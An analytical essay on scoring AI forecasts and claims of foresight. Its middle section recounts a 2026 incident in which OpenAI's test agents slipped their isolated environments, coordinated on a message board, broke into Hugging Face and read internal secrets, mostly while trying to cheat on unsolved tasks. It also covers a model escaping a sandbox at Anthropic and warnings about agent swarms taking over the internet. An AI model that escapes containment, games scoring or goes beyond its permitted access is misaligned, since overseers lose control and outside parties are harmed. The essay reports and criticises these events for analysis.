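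Todd's comparison is useful, but it contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because nearly all of them depended on how quickly AI would improve. Progress was fast, so anyone who had predicted that was right about mathematics, programming and revenue together, which is closer to one success than to three. "Almost everyone" is also a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test and slightly too high on a programming one.

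Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### From capability to collapse

In Epoch AI's survey, AI's effects proved much harder to forecast than its test scores. Participants expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. The first forecast was too low and the second too high, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both.

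People in the AI industry often say that others should trust their predictions because they have been right so far. In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania replied that they had been right about AI improving very fast, but that the predicted transformation of the world had not followed, and he asked, "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

Tests may exaggerate what AI can do at work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks than METR's measurements suggest, and says the gap is growing. His analysis uses little if any data from Anthropic. METR reported in November that development at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. But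 Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't settle the question yet.

Hanania is right that success with one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee success with the other, but his evidence is much stronger against promises of rapid economic change than against warnings of a collapse. AI can noticeably raise a country's output only if a great many companies reorganise their work, while a collapse might need only a few dozen trading firms, or one piece of software that every bank uses. Growth figures from early 2010 would not have helped anyone predict that year's flash crash. The revenue figures also show that customers are adopting AI faster than expected, whatever its effect on their output.

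A collapse requires several things to go wrong. AI systems must be capable of causing one ($C$), people must deploy them where a failure could spread or cause great damage ($D$), something must trigger the failure in the period ($T$), and the defences must not contain it ($F$). The probability is

$$P(\text{collapse}) = P(C) \times P(D \mid C) \times P(T \mid C, D) \times P(F \mid C, D, T)$$

Two hypothetical forecasters might disagree about every step:

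| Step | Forecaster who expects fast progress | Forecaster who expects slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough | 90% | 30% |
| People deploy them in dangerous places | 20% | 60% |
| Something triggers a failure | 20% | 60% |
| Defences do not contain it | 20% | 60% |
| Collapse | 0.7% | 6.5% |

If AI becomes capable enough, the forecaster who expected fast progress should get the better score. But that forecaster also thinks a collapse is unlikely, and the result doesn't test the other three rows. Once both forecasters accept that the capability exists, their estimates of the chance of a collapse rise to 0.8 and 21.6 per cent, which are further apart than before.

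A survey after the 2022 tournament showed a similar pattern. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, and the experts had put it at 2 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070, they raised these figures to 1 and 6 per cent. The experts' figure had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same progress. Persuading the superforecasters that they had underestimated AI would therefore not have been enough to make them agree with the experts.

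According to Hadshar's summary, the participants also disagreed about whether people would keep AI away from critical systems. Some thought the danger would lead people to do so, while others thought people would put efficiency first. They disagreed about whether people would manage to defend themselves, and some noted that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. An AI system that can find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief, and the outcome may depend on who runs it first. Others argued that a dangerous system might need to succeed only once, in which case luck matters a great deal.

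Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, which is a good reason to take her seriously on how fast AI will improve. Mother Jones quotes her more recent view that if AI improves itself in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She may be right, but the survey didn't test her judgement of conflicts between AI and humanity. Sceptics who correctly predicted a modest effect on GDP haven't had their judgement of such conflicts tested either.

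### Misses that felt avoidable

After ChatGPT came out, Lukas Gloor examined some of his own misses in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*. He had overestimated how much worse COVID-19 would be in countries without lockdowns because he had not foreseen how much frightened people would stay home anyway. He had not expected a chatbot to make the public and politicians take the risks of AI seriously. He also had not considered that companies would connect fairly general AI systems to the internet for profit, which made old debates about whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer seem irrelevant.

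Each time, he felt he could have seen it coming if he had tried a little harder, though he admitted that this feeling might be hindsight bias. He thought he had forecast one quantity well enough but forgotten that people would react to it. The result was an "incongruent" picture, such as a city where the hospitals are overflowing but everybody still goes to restaurants.

The mistake about internet access was probably avoidable, since the argument against it relied on how companies make money and required no knowledge of later events. Kaj Sotala replied that he had discussed the commercial pressure to deploy ever more capable systems in a 2015 article with Roman Yampolskiy and again in a 2018 book chapter, and that he had drawn a diagram in which escape was only one of several routes. He also remembered making the point in old comments that he could no longer find. Given Fischhoff and Beyth's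 experiment on Nixon's trips, that memory should count for much less than the printed chapter. Even the chapter would have been hard to pick out in 2018 among the many other claims being made, and another reader admitted to buying the book without noticing it.

Hindsight probably explains more of the feeling about ChatGPT. Gloor himself thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to have foreseen the public reaction before about 2019, when the earlier model GPT-2 appeared. One commenter concluded that forecasters generally underestimate how strongly people respond to danger. That lesson would not have helped the participants in the 2025 survey, who had all lived through the excitement over ChatGPT and expected far more public concern than there was. This is a weak test of the lesson, since it rests on one poll question.

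Gloor suggested writing detailed scenarios, which might help forecasters notice when they have forgotten how people would react. Such scenarios would not necessarily make their probabilities more accurate, since the experts on the Cuban missile crisis overestimated the probability of war when they considered each route to it separately. Gloor's list includes only reactions he didn't expect, so it can't show whether he usually underestimates how people respond.

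## The Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was far too small to count as a sudden AI-driven collapse. But the break-in surprised the people running the tests, and critics soon said that OpenAI had ignored warnings. Many of those warnings have dates, so readers can check how much anyone had foreseen.

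### What happened and how much harm it did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolated test environments to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around that isolation and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. An unreleased research model did most of this. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep all of them apart.

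Many of the agents were stuck on test tasks and looking for ways to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone's AI agents had breached its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover that the agents were their own, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

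The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

### What outsiders could have known

Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident in April. A researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send back a message. The model did so and also found a way to reach the wider internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. This was probably the best public warning, because it involved a current model that had gone beyond its instructions. However, the researcher had told Mythos to escape, which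 nobody had told OpenAI's agents to do. Although Anthropic knew about the danger, its own models also hacked real systems during tests, as it had to disclose after the Hugging Face breach.

The motive was also familiar, because researchers have known for about a decade that AI agents exploit loopholes in how their work is scored. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI points to an old experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

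On 7 July, days before the attack, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying the industry was "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He was criticising tests for revealing too little and did not mention agents escaping from them, although his remark sounds prescient now.

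Some of the evidence came out only after the breach. The security company Xbow said on 22 July that one of its agents had broken into a system and stolen credentials seven months earlier, when staff forgot to switch on its safeguards during a lab test (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). In August Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said a prototype there had strayed beyond its operator's home network in 2019. Both accounts may well be true, but they are much weaker evidence of foresight than accounts published before the breach. Antani also accused the big AI companies of "fear-mongering", according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). He was claiming to have known that agents escape, but he didn't seem very alarmed by it.

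### What OpenAI's staff had seen

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents on the board and decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

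The company says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it says that they "should have", which admits a mistake. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out the difference.

Another sign came to light only in September, when an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called this a "clear warning sign" in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. But Wiedermann-Moeller complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the probing at the time, so this is evidence of poor monitoring, not of a bad decision in May. The link to July is also uncertain. Metz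 and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents also found Hugging Face credentials in late May, and that OpenAI thought this was unrelated to the later breach.

### The two employees' emails

The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. DT Next reprinted the article as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

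The executives did answer, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. Answering arguably makes their decision look worse, because they had considered the concern and put the release date first.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. Some of those researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had not acted immediately. Pusateri also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster". In the remarks quoted, he neither disputed the emails nor defended the executives' answer to them. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters had seen the messages. They paraphrased the emails and gave no exact dates, so outsiders can't judge how precise the warning was.

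The table sorts the main warnings and signs by the four levels of prediction.

| Warning or sign | When | Public before the breach? | Levels it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbow's lab accident | About December 2025 | No | Possibility, part of the mechanism |
| Anthropic's account of Mythos | April 2026 | Yes | Possibility, part of the mechanism |
| Employees' emails | Months before July | No | Possibility, and a reason it might go unnoticed |
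| Agents seen on the internet and the message board | Late May | No | Possibility, much of the mechanism |
| Security alert | 27 June | No | Possibility, much of the mechanism |
| Slater's remark | 7 July | Yes | Possibility at most |

None of them gave a probability or a date for an attack on another company, or predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves. However, anyone who had understood the message board in May could have seen the agents starting to organise.

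### Was the warning specific enough to act on?

There is a good case that the employees' complaints about monitoring identified the right gap. They did not need to predict a break-in at Hugging Face, because better monitoring is a precaution against many kinds of accident. OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in question. It later concluded that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

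But that conclusion suffers from hindsight. OpenAI says it used what it had learned about this incident to improve its monitoring during the investigation, so it may have tested the software partly on behaviour it had just tuned the software to catch. OpenAI doesn't say in the blog post how often the software would have raised false alarms. Staff also carried on with the test after receiving an alert on 27 June, so more alerts would have helped only if somebody had been willing to stop it.

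The cost-loss rule suggests that the executives should have asked whether monitoring would reduce the expected loss from a break-in by more than it cost. Suppose, for illustration, that proper monitoring would have cost $10 million in computing and delay, and that a break-in would have cost $200 million in repairs and paused research. The monitoring would have been worth buying if it cut the chance of a break-in by more than five percentage points. When the employees wrote, reasonable people might have disagreed about whether it would, but once a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, it was much harder to argue that the risk was too small to justify monitoring.

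The other reading is that the emails stand out only because of what followed. A complaint that a company doesn't monitor its models enough would have looked just as prophetic after almost any accident during testing, such as an agent deleting a database or leaking a model. The article doesn't report that the employees mentioned an escape, an outside victim or cooperation between agents. Reporters also looked for warnings after the breach, when they knew which ones mattered, much as people reading the Pearl Harbor messages after the attack could pick out the relevant ones.

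The emails are fairly good evidence that executives accepted a risk they should have reduced, but weak evidence that the two employees foresaw the break-in. The events OpenAI's staff saw in late May and June are a stronger basis for criticizing the company, because by then the agents had done a smaller version of what they did in July.

### How many other warnings came to nothing?

It is unknown how many other concerns OpenAI's employees raised in the same months. The New York Times reported that workers had raised concerns "for months", some about vulnerabilities in software the company used to manage safety, but neither the newspaper nor OpenAI has published a count.

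The more complaints employees made, the weaker the evidence that a matching email reflects insight. Suppose that the tests had 20 weak points and that each complaint named one of them at random. With five complaints, the chance that at least one named the weak point that later failed would be 23 per cent. With 40, it would be 87 per cent, and a matching email would be almost no evidence of insight.

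Even a full count would need careful interpretation. A complaint that wasn't followed by an incident was not necessarily a false alarm, because the weakness may have been real and the company lucky. OpenAI should have acted on all 40 complaints if they were all correct and the problems were easy to fix. But if most were mistaken, it would be unfair to blame the executives for failing to pick out the two that later looked right. An investigator would need to see every complaint, with its date, what it asked for and what that would have required.

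The credit for foresight could easily have gone to an outside company instead. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, which could have let them read employees' messages. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. If thieves had used that flaw first, Hacktron would have been known for giving the warning that was ignored, and the two employees' emails might never have reached a newspaper.

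Records of this kind may become scarcer. In October OpenAI defended firing safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust, while the researchers said the firings would make their colleagues afraid to raise concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). If they are right, investigators of the next incident will find fewer written warnings, and the company will look less negligent even though it is no safer.

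### The cause decides who gets the credit

Who seems to have foreseen the breach also depends on what caused it. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. If that is the main cause, most of the credit should go to those who complained about security. OpenAI also blamed its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. On that explanation, more credit should go to the researchers who had spent years studying reward hacking. Both causes seem to have been necessary, so both groups deserve some credit.

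The attribution was much shakier in November 2026, when four large American organisations had outages within five days.

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and office services, for nearly 24 hours | An undetected software bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Departures across the United States, for more than four hours | New equipment overloaded an old air traffic communications network |
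| 16 November | Payments and online banking at JPMorgan Chase, for hours | A software bug |
| 16 November | Departures at United Airlines, briefly | A technology problem, with few details |

The grounding was the most serious. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered it after radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of its 22 main control centres. Airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights that day, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. Investigators focused on a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas, but had not yet found out why it caused an overload.

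Stranded travellers wondered whether a cyberattack was to blame, and the novelist Stephen King wrote that aliens had landed (Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026)). Then on 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry had blamed "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The contact thought that programs that write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems.

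Mullin was repeating somebody else's opinion, though he said it "kind of makes sense to me". According to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), he offered no technical evidence. In the same interview he called the outages "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98 per cent certain they were not a cyberattack, but he gave no probability that AI was involved. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) included his denial of a cyberattack but presented the AI theory as his own.

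People who had warned about AI quickly received credit, or claimed it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that the AI critic Gary Marcus treated the interview as a turning point. In *The White House Said It Was Not AI Before Anyone Had Checked*, Coleman (2026), a little-known blogger, listed the outages alongside the Hugging Face breach and wrote that he had "warned about this for months". He also cited statements by Amodei and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The investigations had barely begun, so the criticism in his title is fair, but he did not wait for them either. The warnings he cited were about losing control of AI, not about outages.

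If the official explanations are right, the credit belongs to predictions that did not depend on AI. Anyone who had said that the FAA's old equipment was likely to fail was right about the mechanism, and had a base rate to work from. A fault in another FAA system halted departures in January 2023, so there have been two such stops in the 25 years since the attacks of September 2001, or about 8 per cent a year. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Lichtenberg also mentions, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, without giving dates, that small faults will sometimes combine into large failures in complex, tightly connected systems.

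Four outages in five days could be a coincidence. If outages big enough for the national news happened independently 40 times a year (an invented figure), the chance of four or more in any particular five-day period would be only about 0.25 per cent. But a year contains 73 such periods, so the chance that at least one has four or more would be about 17 per cent, and over ten years about 84 per cent. Reporters also notice more outages once they are looking for them. By 17 November the list had grown to include sign-in problems at the hotel company Marriott.

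AI could still have played some part. Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage, but Chase and the FAA explained only what failed, not whether anyone had used AI to write the software. The companies were also largely investigating themselves. The case for an indirect role is stronger for another outage that week, on an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to urgent repairs of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, according to Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and NSA*. AI had helped to find those flaws. The NSA, however, said the network went down during routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, anyone who predicted that AI would find flaws faster than organisations could safely repair them deserves some credit for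 foreseeing the NSA outage, but not for foreseeing the grounded flights.

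## How to test a leader's claim to have seen it coming

If AI causes a collapse, some executives, researchers and officials will say they predicted it, and many will have a quotation to support the claim. The following procedure tests such claims. Judges can do most of the work before a collapse, which is the best time to do it.

1. Find the original statement, with its date, and copy out the whole passage. Reporters shorten warnings, and speakers misremember them.
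2. Decide which of the four levels it reached: possibility, mechanism, probability or timing. A leader who said only that a collapse could happen can't claim to have known when.
3. Write down what would have counted as a miss. If nothing would have, the statement was not a forecast.
4. Collect the person's other forecasts, including those of events that never came. Without them, constant alarm can pass for foresight.
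5. Compare the statement with what peers were saying on the same information. A leader who repeated a common view may have been right but deserves little personal credit.
6. Check that the collapse happened in the way the person described. Roubini and Rosa named the right year for a crisis in 2020, but not the pandemic that caused it.
7. Compare the person's words with what they did and what they stood to gain. A warning that also helps the speaker's business is weaker evidence of what the speaker believed.
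8. Ask people who don't know the outcome to rate the statement. Everyone else will find it clearer than it was.

Judges should collect these ratings now, while nobody knows the outcome. Following Fischhoff's experiments, they could tell one group of raters that trading agents had crashed the markets, another that a payment network had failed, and a third that ten years had passed quietly. Each group would then rate how well the same statement, with the speaker's name removed, had predicted the outcome they were given. If all three groups thought it had done well, the statement was too vague to be a forecast. If nobody rated a statement before the collapse, an older language model trained only on text from before then might serve as a rater, though somebody would have to check its ratings against people's.

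Raters should also write down the probability they think the speaker meant. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Most warnings about AI use the word "could", which is even vaguer.

### Amodei's swarm of agents

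Amodei's warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is easier to test than most because he gave a time frame. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was writing about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face that July. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as willing to misbehave, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and he thought this might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He published the essay on 12 September 2026, so the window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

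News reports soon made the claim stronger. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms "could take over the internet" in as little as six months, omitting the words "be capable of". The headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* did the same. The evidence needed to refute Amodei depends on which version people remember.

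| Reading | What would count as a miss by 12 September 2027 |
|---|---|
| A swarm will take over the internet | No takeover |
| A misaligned swarm would be able to take over the internet | Independent tests show that the best models can't do it |
| Amodei is worried that a swarm might be able to | Nothing |

The reading about ability is the fairest, because it keeps his meaning and could still turn out to be false. To test it, an outside group could build a simulated network of 100,000 computers and see whether the best models, including unreleased ones, could keep control of most of it for a month against professional defenders. The judges would also have to decide what "entire" means. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers, but nobody would say it had taken over the internet. If nobody has run such a test by September 2027, a summer without a takeover won't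 show whether he was right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a claim of this type before. In July 2023 he told a Senate committee that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The three years ended without such an attack. But his warning was about what AI would make possible, and in May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because, after testing it, the company could not rule out that it would give dangerous help. His supporters can therefore say he was right, and his critics can call the warning a false alarm. Anthropic ran those tests itself, so outsiders have good reason to want their own this time.

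Amodei's other forecasts lean early. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* claimed only that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, so that forecast is open until 2030. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be "considerably further out", which no arrival date could refute.

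Many of Amodei's peers were already worried about large AI disasters. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe if nothing changed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the period ran to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the 18 risks, and a botnet that did the damage Amodei described would count as a catastrophe. He proposed a shorter period than the panel but gave no probability. His main addition was the swarm, which he took from an incident that everyone in the industry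 had just read about.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly supported his call to slow down (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). In their quoted replies, none of them endorsed the 6-to-12-month window. If a collapse came in that window, they could claim to have agreed with him, but they would have no forecast of their own to show.

Amodei also told CBS News that he hadn't fully understood what such rapid progress would mean, according to WLTV's *Amodei*. This admission is to his credit, and it would be hard to reconcile with a later claim that he had seen everything coming.

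If Anthropic's chief executive showed that he had foreseen the collapse, he would also bear more responsibility for it. By the cost-loss rule, even a 1 per cent chance of $300 billion in damage justifies spending up to $3 billion on precautions that would prevent it. If one of Anthropic's own models caused the collapse, the September essay would be the best evidence that he had known enough to act.

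### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, so people take his warnings seriously. But his best-known dated forecast was wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

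Both periods are over, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them in 2025, about 55 per cent more than when he spoke. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His explanation fits part of what he said in 2016, since AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if hospitals will need far fewer of them, and he overlooked how much else radiologists do, such as advising doctors and performing procedures. "Wrong about the timing" also has to count as a miss, because the timing was most of the forecast, and without a date nothing that happens to radiologists could ever prove him wrong.

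This was only one forecast, and it came from a man who had been right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were not. But it suggests that he is better at predicting AI's capabilities than their consequences, and his warnings about extinction are mostly about consequences.

Hinton has put the chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* repeated in 2026. In a 2024 talk he said his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he gave the lower one because other people he knew disagreed. That was reasonable, but a judge has to decide beforehand which number to score. Even the lower one is far above the 3 per cent that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction by 2100.

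A quiet decade would hardly count against him. If the chance is 15 per cent over 30 years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving the first ten is

$$0.85^{10/30} \approx 0.95$$

A financial crash caused by trading agents wouldn't confirm his forecast either, because he predicted extinction. If he were right, nobody could credit him afterwards, because nobody would survive.

### Marcus's two predictions

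Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, says that AI companies are reckless and that their technology is weaker than they claim. In May 2023 he told the Senate that the world faced a "perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, lack of adequate regulation, and inherent unreliability".

At least one of Marcus's dated predictions was a striking success. In December 2022 he wrote that 2023 might well bring the first death by chatbot. The following March, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the chatbot. However, "might well" doesn't show how likely Marcus thought such a death was.

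Marcus's record on AI progress is more mixed. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and AI systems then improved faster than nearly all forecasters expected. He has replied that the wall he meant was unreliable reasoning, which persisted. He was also right that no system would do more than four of his ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. He has bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI won't manage eight of ten such tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if he wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Those odds make Marcus's side worth taking for anyone who puts Brundage's chance of winning below 91 per cent, so a win for Marcus would be only weak evidence that he had judged progress well.

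His two views are compatible. A careless company can do great harm with a bad product, and unreliable software may well be more dangerous in a bank than reliable software. But holding both views gives him two ways to look right, because people would remember his warnings about the companies if AI caused a disaster and his remarks about the hype if nothing happened. A judge should score the views separately and ask how any collapse happened. A collapse caused by agents failing at simple tasks would support both views. A highly skilled attack by a swarm of agents would support his view of the companies and count heavily against his view of the technology. Ten years without a disaster, while banks and hospitals used AI everywhere with little regulation, would count against his warning about the companies.

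### Barr's warning about bank runs

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that traders relying on AI models might behave like a herd and disrupt markets, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported. He also described a newer danger from AI agents, which could notice signs of trouble at a bank and move a customer's money at once, whereas customers now order each transfer themselves. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could develop in minutes, faster than the bank or its regulators could respond, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Barr was speaking for himself, not the Fed.

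In the remarks reported, Barr described a possibility and a mechanism but gave neither a probability nor a date. On the separate question of whether the AI investment boom would end badly, he said, "Only time will tell," according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The speech also covered cyberattacks, rogue agents, market manipulation and AI companies' debts, so some part of it would match almost any financial disaster involving AI, or a fall in AI shares. A judge should give him credit only for the paragraph that describes what happened.

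Barr had already warned about herding in February 2025, when he said generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk (2025). Breeden gave a similar warning in June 2026. Gary Gensler, who had described the mechanism in a 2020 paper with Lily Bailey, went much further in October 2023. Then chair of the SEC, he told the Financial Times that without intervention it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would cause a financial crisis within a decade. Gensler therefore deserves more credit than Barr if the crisis comes, and more blame if it doesn't. Barr's "could" gives no probability to score, but if Gensler's "nearly unavoidable" means 95 per cent and no such crisis has happened by October 2033, his Brier score will be 0.90.

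Barr's point about customers' AI agents is more original, although it is a sensible extrapolation from a bank run he had seen. On 9 March 2023, when he was in charge of bank supervision at the Fed, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, many of them by phone or computer. The bank failed the next morning. In his review of the failure the following month, he said that social media and technology might have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs.

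His actions have been consistent with his words. In June 2025 he voted against a proposal to relax a capital requirement for the largest American banks. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* reported that in November he worried aloud that the United States would "lower our guardrails" too far. In Milan he asked for banks to verify a customer's consent to each action an agent takes, and for technical limits on what agents can do. Banks could adopt both without knowing the chance of a run. Limits on the size or speed of withdrawals might stop a run in which customers wanted their agents to withdraw the money, but consent checks would not.

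### After a collapse and after ten quiet years

If a swarm of escaped agents disabled several payment networks in June 2027, and customers' AI agents detected the trouble and emptied three large banks within an hour, all four men could claim to have predicted it. The table covers this scenario and one in which nothing of the kind happens before December 2036. For each, it gives the likely popular verdicts and what a judge who had followed the procedure could say.

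| | Popular verdict after the collapse | Popular verdict after ten quiet years | A fairer judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | He told us nine months ahead | He cried wolf to sell his product | The collapse would bear out the danger and the window, but he gave no probability. Quiet years would show little without tests of ability. |
| Hinton | The godfather of AI warned us | It was the radiologists all over again | His number was for extinction over 30 years, and neither outcome tests it much. |
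| Marcus | He said the companies were reckless | He said it was all hype | He made two claims, and each outcome could count against one of them. |
| Barr | He described the run exactly | Nobody remembers the speech | He was early on customers' agents and one of many on herding. He made no forecast to score. |

The popular verdicts change completely with the outcome, although the men said the same things in both cases. The fairer judgements change much less, and only where the outcome is evidence, as it would be for Barr's mechanism.

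The quiet decade is also ambiguous for Amodei and Barr because both asked for precautions. If companies slowed down and banks restricted agents, their supporters could say the warnings had worked, as engineers did after Y2K. Each man could reduce this problem by stating his probabilities now, with and without the precautions.

### Warners with a stake in the technology

People disagree about whether to trust executives who warn about their own products. The abstract of Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* treats such warnings as a reason to worry because they come from the industry rather than from politicians. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that others suspect the companies of wanting an excuse to slow spending that they can't recover. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the view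 that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's public share listing, which was due on 19 November, about two months after the essay.

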